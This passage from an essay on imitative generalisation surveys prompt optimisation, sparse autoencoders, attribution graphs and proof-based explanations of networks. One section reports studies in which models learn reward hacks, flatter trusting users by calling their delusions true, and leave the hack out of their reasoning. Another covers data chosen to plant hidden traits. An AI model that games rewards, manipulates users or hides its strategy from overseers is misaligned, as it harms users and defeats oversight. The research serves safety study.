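So gradient descent is not always the more efficient way to learn. Agrawal and colleagues credit the result to what language models have already learnt about language, which limits what the result implies for z. The advice could be short because gradient descent on a vast amount of text had already taught the model what parishes and regions are, and the prompt does not contain that knowledge. The reinforcement learning runs also stopped at 24,000 rollouts, while Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers use up to hundreds of thousands. Text seems to be an efficient way to record a few lessons about a task, but z has to hold far more than that.

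*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to any text that has a scoring function. A candidate z would qualify, although its score would have to come from human judgements or a model of them.

### Prompt optimisation and legible learning

The closest thing to a working test of imitative generalisation is an attempt to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than by doing the job well. Reinforcement learning sometimes teaches models to do this, and the strategy is then hidden in the weights. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), instead used GEPA, a prompt optimiser, so that whatever it learnt had to appear in the system prompt, the instructions that a model sees before each conversation. They call this kind of method legible learning because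 people can read the result of training.

They built three environments with deliberate flaws in the scoring:

- **Hinted MMLU.** The model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint whenever there is one.
- **Targeted Sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes on past conversations show that some of them follow AI advice uncritically and others check it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users.
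- **Word Chain.** The model links words through familiar phrases, as in "rock", "roll" and "dice", and then criticises its own chain. A grader reads the criticism and may reject links whose flaws the model has admitted.

Biddulph and Carroll compared the optimised prompts with the reasoning that models trained by reinforcement learning wrote before answering (their chains of thought). Most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. In all three environments, models that hacked about as often after reinforcement learning mentioned the hack less consistently. In Targeted Sycophancy, those models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user, but very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting users differently. One optimised prompt set out the whole procedure, telling the model to look in its notes for signs that a user consulted professionals or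 checked facts, to treat such a user's suspicions as a delusion, and to tell trusting users that their suspicions were objectively true.

The comparison somewhat favours the prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning. They expect a chain of thought to reveal more when a hack takes planning, as in programming tasks.

Text is also easy to edit. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions that described hacking and keep the rest. In general, hacking and the flawed reward both fell, while performance by the standard the designers cared about rose. The useful advice and the hacking instructions were in separate sentences, whereas useful and unwanted behaviour are rarely so separate in a network's weights.

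An unreadable network can help with the search. Biddulph and Carroll trained a "teacher" model on the same task by reinforcement learning and gave GEPA examples of the teacher's answers. This closed part of the gap between the two methods, even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning. The approach loosely resembles Barnes's idea of starting from a trained network, since gradient descent finds the strategy and the text only has to describe it.

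In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, which is a bad sign for finding z this way. Biddulph and Carroll think that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words, though they also expect large improvements from better optimisers. Their environments were simple and each central hack can be described in a sentence, so the gap could well be larger for knowledge with no short description. To find what the prompt had missed, a reader of *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* proposed comparing the activations of the two models, using interpretability tools to describe the difference, adding that description to the prompt and running GEPA again.

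Some prompts also had effects that were not obvious from their wording. After the deletions, leftover phrases sometimes still caused hacking, though less than before. An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another prompt, which described the model as a logic engine interacting with a grading script, made it more likely to copy a wrong answer from a hint that looked like such a script. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably spot phrases like these. That seems reasonable for a single prompt, but much less so for a z as long as a library.

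A prompt also leaves out whatever the model does without instructions. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the prompt did not need to tell it to skip that step. Biddulph and Carroll had to make the request for criticism much more forceful. An optimised prompt records only what changed during the search, but z must also contain what the model knew before it.

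### How this differs from imitative generalisation

Another reader of *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* saw "big similarities to imitative generalization" and knew of no other experiments on the idea. The most important difference is that a language model reads the prompt, while people would read z. The model already has relevant knowledge, so a few words may be enough to elicit a whole strategy. People without that knowledge need a full explanation, which makes z longer and harder to find. On the other hand, the phrase about a logic engine worked because of a quirk in how the model reacts to prompts. A z read by people, or by a good imitation of them, would have to work on people, so it couldn't rely on that quirk.

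GEPA also has no human prior. Its prompts are readable because a language model writes them, but nothing in the search penalises a rule for being implausible or unwelcome. In the husky example, people would penalise the white-pixel rule during the search. GEPA would adopt such a rule if it raised the score, and people would have to notice it afterwards. Noticing is not very hard in Biddulph and Carroll's environments, because anyone can see what is wrong with encouraging delusions. In an unfamiliar science, a reader might not know which instructions to delete.

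### Finding numbers first and words afterwards

A method from September 2026 comes close to Christiano's idea of searching through numbers and reading out the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studies data that teaches a model something people cannot see in it. The researchers told a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then had it continue lists of numbers. A copy of the model trained on those numbers can come to prefer cats too, although the numbers seem unrelated to animals. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

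Instead of training the copy's weights, Hu and colleagues looked for a system prompt, s, that would make the model likely to write the same numbers. They minimised the average of −log p(y | x, s), where x is a request to continue a list and y is the teacher's continuation. This is the part of z's score that measures fit to the data, with a language model in place of the person and no prior. If s* is the teacher's own prompt, the expected loss is

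L(s) = constant + average KL divergence of p(y | x, s) from p(y | x, s*).

The divergence is never negative and is zero when s = s*, so no prompt can do better than the teacher's. A short, readable solution exists by construction, and the experiment tests whether a search can find it.

SALVE begins with a soft prompt, 128 lists of numbers that take the place of words at the model's input. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to fit the data. SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, and the model puts the numbers into words. The answers are often too general, so SALVE builds up the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it tries 16 next sentences for each of four drafts, which makes 768 candidate texts in total. After each round, it keeps the four drafts that best fit a sample of 256 examples.

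Hu and colleagues ran each method 20 times, on data from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls.

| Method | Loss on new data (lower is better) | Prompts that name the animal |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.523 | – |
| A language model proposes prompts (OPRO) | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |
| Gradients guide the replacement of words (GCG) | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG with a penalty for unreadable text | 0.517 | 0 of 20 |
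| Gradients adjust the odds of each possible word (GBDA) | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA with a penalty for unreadable text | 0.558 | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| The teacher's own prompt | 0.410 | – |

SALVE's prompts closed about three-quarters of the gap between using no prompt and using the teacher's own prompt. With SALVE's prompts, the model named the target animal as its favourite 88 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent without a prompt.

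The other methods failed in ways that matter for z. OPRO's language model was given examples and scores but could not detect the pattern, so it wrote fluent advice about number puzzles that fitted worse than no prompt at all. GBDA closed more than 60 per cent of the gap, but its prompts were gibberish. A z like that would help a model predict D, but people could learn nothing from it, and when Hu and colleagues added a penalty for unreadable text, the entire gain disappeared. In a separate test, the teacher's answers openly reflected its instruction, and several of the methods that had failed on the numbers recovered prompts related to that instruction. This may explain why GEPA does well on its own tasks, where a language model can usually see from the record what went wrong. The knowledge that z is meant to capture often can't be seen in the examples, so a search guided by gradients looks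 more promising for finding it.

Hu and colleagues also tried SALVE on real data, in which people or models had marked one of two answers as better. From 740,000 pairs, they selected 25,000 that would encourage a hidden trait, either flattery or a wish to harm people. For almost every model they tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait. But one prompt about flattering people also contained a warning about judging carbohydrates, which had nothing to do with the data. Fitting a prompt to the data doesn't remove every false sentence, because SALVE scores each draft as a whole and an irrelevant remark may barely lower the score.

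Nobody understands well how models put soft prompts into words. Hu and colleagues add that one prompt can express much less than a change to all the weights, so it may describe only a dataset's most prominent effects. They suggest dividing the data into parts and finding a prompt for each, so the result would be more like a guidebook with many entries. The hidden pattern in most of their datasets also came from a short English prompt written beforehand, so SALVE's success, like that of the introspection adapters, may not carry over to knowledge that nobody has yet put into words.

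## What goes wrong when people try to label the parts of a network?

Some knowledge is hard to put into prose, and prose can't be optimised by gradient descent. Both problems are smaller if z is a neural network with written labels on its parts. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes imagines a label that neuron 327 indicates dog ears and another that the last neuron indicates a husky. A labeller who trusts these labels runs the network on a new photograph and looks at which parts respond. If the parts for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat are all active, the labeller can answer "husky", as well as other questions about the dog.

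The labels can be short because they only have to name what each part detects, not explain how the network gets from pixels to ears. Gradient descent can still adjust the weights. People can also use their prior to judge the connections between parts. If the part labelled "snow" can activate the part labelled "husky" without any contribution from ears, tail or coat, they can reject that z as implausible. Barnes hopes that searching for a z with a high prior would force the labels to make sense, although a false label may fit D as well as a true one.

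All this requires a network to have parts that people can name. Finding those parts is the work of mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, divides this work into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking whether the descriptions are true. The problems begin when researchers try to split the network into parts.

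### Three features in two neurons

Early researchers labelled individual neurons, each of which produces one number in a layer's activations, but found that many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron.

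Suppose a layer with two neurons has to record three features: pointed ears, a car wheel and printed lettering. It can use three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, with (1, 0) for ears, (−0.5, 0.87) for a wheel and (−0.5, −0.87) for lettering. If several features are present, their directions add together. To read off one feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero.

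| Features in the picture | Activations | Reading for ears | Reading for wheel | Reading for lettering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lettering | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ears and wheel | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature comes through perfectly when it appears alone. Two together come through at half strength, and all three cancel out. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely appear together. If each of the three appears in one picture in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 3 pictures in 10,000, so the network gains a third feature and only rarely makes a mistake.

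Neither neuron now has a simple, true label. One is positive for ears and negative for wheels and lettering, and the other is positive for wheels, negative for lettering and unaffected by ears. Older statistical methods for finding directions do not help either. Sharkey and colleagues explain that these methods cannot find more directions than there are numbers in the list of activations, so here they would find at most two.

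### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the hidden directions. It is a small network with a long list of candidate directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons. Given the activations x, it assigns each entry i in the list a strength fᵢ(x), which is zero or more. It then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimises as

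L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · sparsity(f(x)).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using many entries, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets its weight. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many entries can be active at once. After training, researchers label an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

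Only the error term is directly connected to the network under study. Researchers add the penalty in the hope that the shortest description of the activations will use the same features as the network. Sometimes it does. Sharkey and colleagues mention a single entry that classified sentences in a standard language test more accurately than the test's official labels. But the entries go wrong in several ways, and each would damage a z built from them.

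**Unexplained error.** In 2024 researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. Other researchers could predict much of the missing part from the activations with a simple linear formula, so it is not just noise. A z made only of the labelled entries would score worse on D, and keeping the remainder as an unlabelled part would leave some of z a black box.

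**Splitting and absorption.** A longer list reduces the error but tends to produce worse parts. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example of splitting, in which a larger autoencoder may have separate entries for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Absorption is harder to notice. If one entry stands for female names and another for the name Lily, training tends to turn the general entry into one for female names except Lily.

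To see why, suppose the network represents "female name" and "Lily" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1. With one entry for each direction, the word "Lily" activates both at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. If the Lily entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activations alone at a strength of 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The reconstruction error is zero either way. A limit on the number of active entries has the same effect, since using one entry instead of two leaves room for another. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a case with two entries, that both kinds of constraint strictly favour splitting and absorption over the correct features when the reconstructions are equally good.

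The loss also favours entries for combinations of features. In the layer with two neurons, reconstructing a picture with ears and a wheel exactly from the true features gives a loss of 2λ. A fourth entry that points at (0.5, 0.87) reduces this to λ. An autoencoder with spare entries can therefore lower its loss by learning "ears and a wheel" as a single part, even though the network never represented it as one.

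Shortening the list of entries does not solve the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review from September 2026, describes the opposite fault, called hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few entries merges features that often occur together. The review adds that nobody can call a merged entry a mistake without first specifying which features the autoencoder should have found. Nobody has a list of those features for a real language model. *Tree SAE* changes the training to discourage these faults by arranging entries in a hierarchy, and *C²R* does so by comparing entries across many inputs. Such changes can bring the entries closer to human concepts, but they add more assumptions about what those concepts are like.

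**Missing concepts.** An autoencoder can miss concepts that matter little in its training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations did. When researchers look for a particular useful concept, more often than not they find no small set of entries that captures it. The list of entries may be too short, the training text may be too narrow, or the network may not divide up the subject as people do. An overseer would have trouble telling which explanation is right, and only the last would mean that z is complete without the concept.

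**Labels that are too broad.** A good entry can still get a bad label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic describe an entry involved in addition. From examples of text alone, they had taken it to mean that a sum ends in 5. When they checked it against every possible pair of two-digit numbers, they found that it responded only when the numbers being added ended in 6 and 9. They say their labels are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when an entry is active. They expect the problem to be worse for subjects like refusal, where a model may have dozens of closely related entries and there is no complete set of inputs to check them against.

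Labels also depend on which examples the labeller sees. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study in which people gave the same direction very different meanings when the examples came from different datasets. This is a problem for imitative generalisation because people would write the labels while looking at D and then rely on them in D′. If D has no beaches, for example, they might label a part "snow" when it responds to both snow and white sand.

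### Attribution graphs

Even a perfect list of features would not explain a network, because it would leave out how the features affect one another. The most ambitious attempt to trace those effects in a commercial language model is Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to produce one word in response to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues make one as follows.

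1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the model's layers of neurons will output, using a few features from a long list. The list for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.
2. For a given prompt, they replace the layers of neurons with these features. They add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the features miss, and hold the model's attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between words.
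3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection. Because attention is fixed, the contributions simply add up.
4. A program removes features and connections with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.
5. People label the features that remain and group related ones into larger units called supernodes.
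6. They suppress or strengthen a supernode in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas and then, together with "capital", to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model represents the intermediate step, although the graph also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

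This is roughly what one would want from a labelled z, but it is the exception. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the findings they describe cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic adds that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. At three hours each, a million prompts would take 1,500 years of full-time work, and D may hold far more than a million examples.

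In some failures, the graph leaves out the part that matters. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with the correct one as option B. The graph linked the answer to a feature that responds to text following "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model makes that choice through attention, which the method holds fixed. In another case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

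Imitative generalisation also needs connections that hold across all inputs, because z has to help people with questions they have not seen yet, and an attribution graph covers only one prompt. The transcoder has fixed weights between its features, but superposition creates many connections in them that mean nothing, which researchers call interference. In the layer with two neurons, the weights contain such a connection between ears and lettering because their directions overlap by −0.5. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model name a game, and found that many had no clear relation to games.

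Giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together removed much of this interference, and many more of the strongest connections then made sense. But how often features are active together depends on the text used to measure it. If that text is D, the weighting may discard a connection that hardly matters in D but matters a great deal in D′. It also tends to miss cases where one feature keeps another from becoming active, since the two are then never active together.

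### Human categories in the supernodes

The graphs would be even harder to read without the supernodes, which people make by hand. In one prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts and forms. The researchers grouped them because the task was to complete an acronym, so it only mattered that the word begins with D. For a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, they put features for Jordan and for other celebrities in one supernode, along with a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. None of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

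In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object that researchers supply the concepts they claim to find in a network. Researchers decide what counts as one concept, where it stops and what to call it, and may then mistake their own categories for a discovery about the model. Pafla and colleagues see this as a problem with the whole project of explaining a model by looking inside it, because they think a network performs well partly because it isn't restricted to a small set of discrete categories.

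The experiments partly answer this. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before they measured the effects of changing them, and replacing the Texas group with the California group would probably not produce "Sacramento" if the groups existed only in the researchers' minds. However, changing a whole group at once cannot show whether its features work as a unit in the model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. "Say 'during'" is therefore people's summary of many narrower features, and those features got narrower as the transcoder got larger.

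z has to be in terms that people can use, so human categories are not in themselves a fault in it. The scoring rule would also penalise a grouping that led to bad predictions. But if the narrower features in a group differ in ways that matter for D′, the supernode's label leaves those differences out, and people who read it will not know about them. In a subject like protein folding, where people have few categories of their own, they may not know how to form the groups.

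Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular models whose weights are public, and others have since tried to reduce the manual work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that tests each feature on prompts that vary one concept at a time and groups features that behave alike. On two well-known circuits for naming capitals, its graphs had an average completeness of 0.83, which roughly means that features rather than error nodes provided 83 per cent of the input to the important nodes. But the replacement score, which counts only influence that runs through features all the way from prompt to answer, was 0.53. The program would save a good deal of labour if it worked as well on other prompts, but it does not settle the objection, because a person or program still has to choose which concepts the prompts vary.

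### Networks trained to be readable

Developers could train a network whose parts are easier to label, instead of taking an ordinary one apart. This is closer to imitative generalisation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried it at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remained. With so few connections, a neuron cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

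To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close some text. For each, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they froze everything else in the network at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense networks that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest intact badly damaged performance.

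The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and attention copies this information to the end of the text. A person could read this description as an entry in z.

Another circuit, which determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, shows why reading circuits might help with D′. Gao and colleagues found that it detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, instead of counting them. An average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. A stray bracket in a comment could also make it give the wrong answer. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too. Someone who understood the circuit could have predicted this failure, even though the error rate on short lists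 gave no reason to expect it.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a given number of weights, making a network sparser also makes it worse at predicting. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is both more readable and better at predicting, but the researchers could not keep their networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think this kind of network is unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. Sparse networks therefore don't currently meet the requirement that z be competitive.

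The team also spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen those three because they looked simple. They already knew which task each circuit performed, and they doubt that anyone could make much progress on the bracket circuit without that knowledge, because its parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network. A z for a new subject would have to make sense to people who do not yet know what tasks the network performs.

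Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not assume a known task. They set single weights to zero, one at a time, and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places. To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new samples. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied also had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply had to recover no more than 25 per cent.

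| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable description. But most of the nonzero weights in the best network had none. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so even a complete set would leave much of the computation unexplained.

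Limiting how many neurons are active may be more efficient than limiting how many connections they have. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) lets only the most active neurons in a group pass on their output. To test readability, a language model described each of 100 neurons from examples, then used the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on new text. Random guessing scores 0.5. A dense network that predicted equally well scored 0.605, and the sparse one scored about 0.87, which is 43 per cent better. The gain is large, but a good label for a neuron need not explain how that neuron works with others.

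Sparse networks still take a lot of compute to train. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, lists this as unsolved, along with the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights. To get around the compute problem, Gao and colleagues suggested training a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In an early test, when they changed the sparse network's record of which kind of quotation mark had opened a text, the dense network became much more likely to close it with the other kind. People might then read the sparse network and use the dense one, but they would depend on the bridges to translate faithfully, including on inputs unlike those the bridges were trained on.

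### The same obstacles on the field's own list

Nearly every obstacle to a labelled z appears among the open problems in Sharkey and colleagues' review, although they did not write it with imitative generalisation in mind.

| Obstacle to a labelled z | Open problem in the review |
|---|---|
| Neurons have no single meaning | Networks do not divide naturally along the lines of their architecture, and the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature |
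| Labelled features leave out part of what the network knows | The reconstruction errors of sparse dictionaries are too high |
| Features split or absorb one another as the list grows | Sparsity is not a good proxy for interpretability |
| The concept that the overseer needs is not on the list | Learnt entries may not contain the concepts needed for practical use |
| Labels are too broad, too narrow or wrong | Describing what components do, and validating the descriptions |
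| Features are labelled but the computation between them is not | Sparse dictionaries break down activations, not the mechanisms that produce them |
| A readable network costs too much | Intrinsic interpretability, or building models that are easier to take apart |

The review also lists extracting knowledge from AI systems to help people model the world better as a goal of the field, and z has the same purpose. Barnes's proposal adds two difficulties. People would have to judge how plausible the whole labelled network is, and a search would have to change labels and weights together while keeping the labels matched to the weights. Research on existing networks can mostly ignore both, because the weights stay fixed while people study them.

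### Whether partial understanding is enough

Many researchers, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, think the field should not wait until all these problems are solved. On this pragmatic view, partial understanding is enough if it helps people with something useful, such as finding a fault in a model or checking it before release. Success at a practical task is also a good test of the understanding, since a mistaken explanation seldom leads to a working repair.

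*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging research by whether its findings lead to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. It asks researchers to say what action a finding supports and to show that it works better than simpler methods. Interpretability has often failed that comparison. In one benchmark the paper cites, changing the prompt or training the model further often controlled its behaviour better than methods based on its internal workings. The paper also describes successes, such as finding mislabelled training examples and removing unwanted associations from a model's weights, none of which needed a complete account of the network. Orgad and colleagues do not dismiss exploratory research, and they doubt that anyone can fully establish what a model is aiming at without interpretability.

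The pragmatic view is persuasive when the problem is known. Someone who wants to detect a particular fault can collect examples of it, build a detector and measure how often it is right, while ignoring the millions of unrelated features. But imitative generalisation is meant for questions that nobody has listed in advance and whose answers people cannot check. If z is missing a fact about transistors, for example, the overseer of the diamond vault will not know to look for it.

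Understanding a network's mechanisms also differs from knowing what it has learnt about the world. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour or to achieve some other practical goal. Someone could do both and still learn little about the world. An engineer might find and repair the part of a network that makes it misjudge a certain family of proteins without learning why any protein folds as it does. An overseer using z needs to know what the network has learnt about proteins, in a form that can be used to make new predictions.

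How much this counts against the pragmatic view depends on whether overseers need access to everything a model knows, which Barnes left open. If a few well-tested detectors can find traces of every dangerous plan, partial understanding may be enough for safety, and imitative generalisation requires more understanding than necessary. But detectors built for known dangers will miss some harmful plans if such plans can depend on any of the millions of things a model has learnt.

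## Does every network have a short and accurate explanation?

People can label a network's parts readably only if the network has a description they can understand. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes says that a given network may have no such description, and names this as a key challenge for both imitative generalisation and microscope AI.

The question is too vague to answer without specifying how short and how accurate the explanation must be. A printout of all the network's weights is perfectly accurate but useless to a reader, and "it recognises dogs" is short but predicts very little. A more useful question is how closely the best explanation of a given length, or one that takes a given effort to check, can account for what the network does. A page might account for nearly everything some networks do, while for others each extra page might add a little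 more until the explanation was as long as the network. Imitative generalisation needs networks of the first kind, because even a small shortfall in z's predictions adds up over D.

### Proofs of different lengths

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this trade-off on very small networks. They trained 151 transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), each with one layer of attention, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and name the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. The researchers then looked for proofs that a network's accuracy was at least a certain figure. A computer carries out most of such a proof, so they measured its length in arithmetic operations.

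With 64 possible numbers in each of 4 places, there are 16,777,216 inputs, and a program can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 141 trillion operations.

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, and then copy whatever they attend to. Because attention takes a weighted average, a program needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Take the input 40, 12, 55, 7. If the network outputs 55 for every arrangement that uses only 55, 7 and 40, and for every arrangement that uses only 55, 7 and 12, it must also output 55 for the original.

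Even shorter proofs group similar cases together and assume the worst about each group. If the program can't show that an input is safe, it counts the input as an error, so the guarantee falls below the true accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. Its third column shows the number of free quantities that someone would have to measure even if the explanation behind the proof were correct.

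| What the proof relies on | Operations | Left unexplained | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every input | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Inputs with three different numbers are enough | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Similar cases grouped, with averages for parts that barely vary | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Similar cases grouped, without those averages | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
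| Attention depends only on a number's size, with a cheap limit on the error | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

At first, a little understanding of the network made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. After that, each further reduction in length lowered the guarantee much more. Across the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees.

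Proofs of the same length also tended to give stronger guarantees when the explanation behind them was closer to the truth. The shortest proofs treat attention as depending on size alone, which is nearly right for all the networks but closer for some than for others. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, and other researchers have since taken it up. Someone turns the explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A vague or false explanation produces a weak guarantee, and a needlessly complicated one produces a long proof.

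This kind of grading needs a mathematical definition of the right answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "husky". Gross and colleagues also note that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks, and that they could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

### Errors without a pattern

The main obstacle they found was the parts of the weights that look like noise. To calculate attention, these networks in effect multiply four tables of numbers together. Each table consists mostly of one simple pattern, plus small leftovers with no apparent structure. When the researchers replaced each table with its simple pattern and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

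Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 errors, each of size 0.01 and either positive or negative. The total is 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically about 1 if the signs are random, because most of the errors cancel. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless someone can show that the errors mostly cancel. The obvious way to show this is to do the whole calculation, but the short proof was meant to avoid that work.

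Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, readable reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If so, a large network might have no short proof of its accuracy even when people understand every pattern in it. They suggest reasoning about the typical case instead of the worst case.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, has pursued this idea for several years through its work on heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. In the example above, a heuristic argument would give a total of about 1. This estimate would be wrong if the errors lined up, but someone who noticed that pattern could add it to the argument and correct the estimate.

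Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of what such an argument can achieve. Suppose a program raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating how often the alarm goes off by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who understood the program well enough to know that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, using only about 3 million inputs.

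ARC uses sampling, in which a program runs the network on random inputs and averages the outputs, as the standard that its estimates have to meet. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly as follows. For every type of network there is an estimating procedure, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, with which the procedure meets three conditions:

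- It takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve on average.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

When ε is 0.01, both methods get as much time as 10,000 runs would take. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but illustrates it with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1 for the average output. A mechanistic procedure that started with an estimate of 0 could count only those hundred inputs, out of perhaps trillions, until it had an explanation of why the rest should be similar.

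An explanation could satisfy these conditions just by stating the network's average output. ARC therefore requires it to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. People test z in much the same way when they use it on every example in D.

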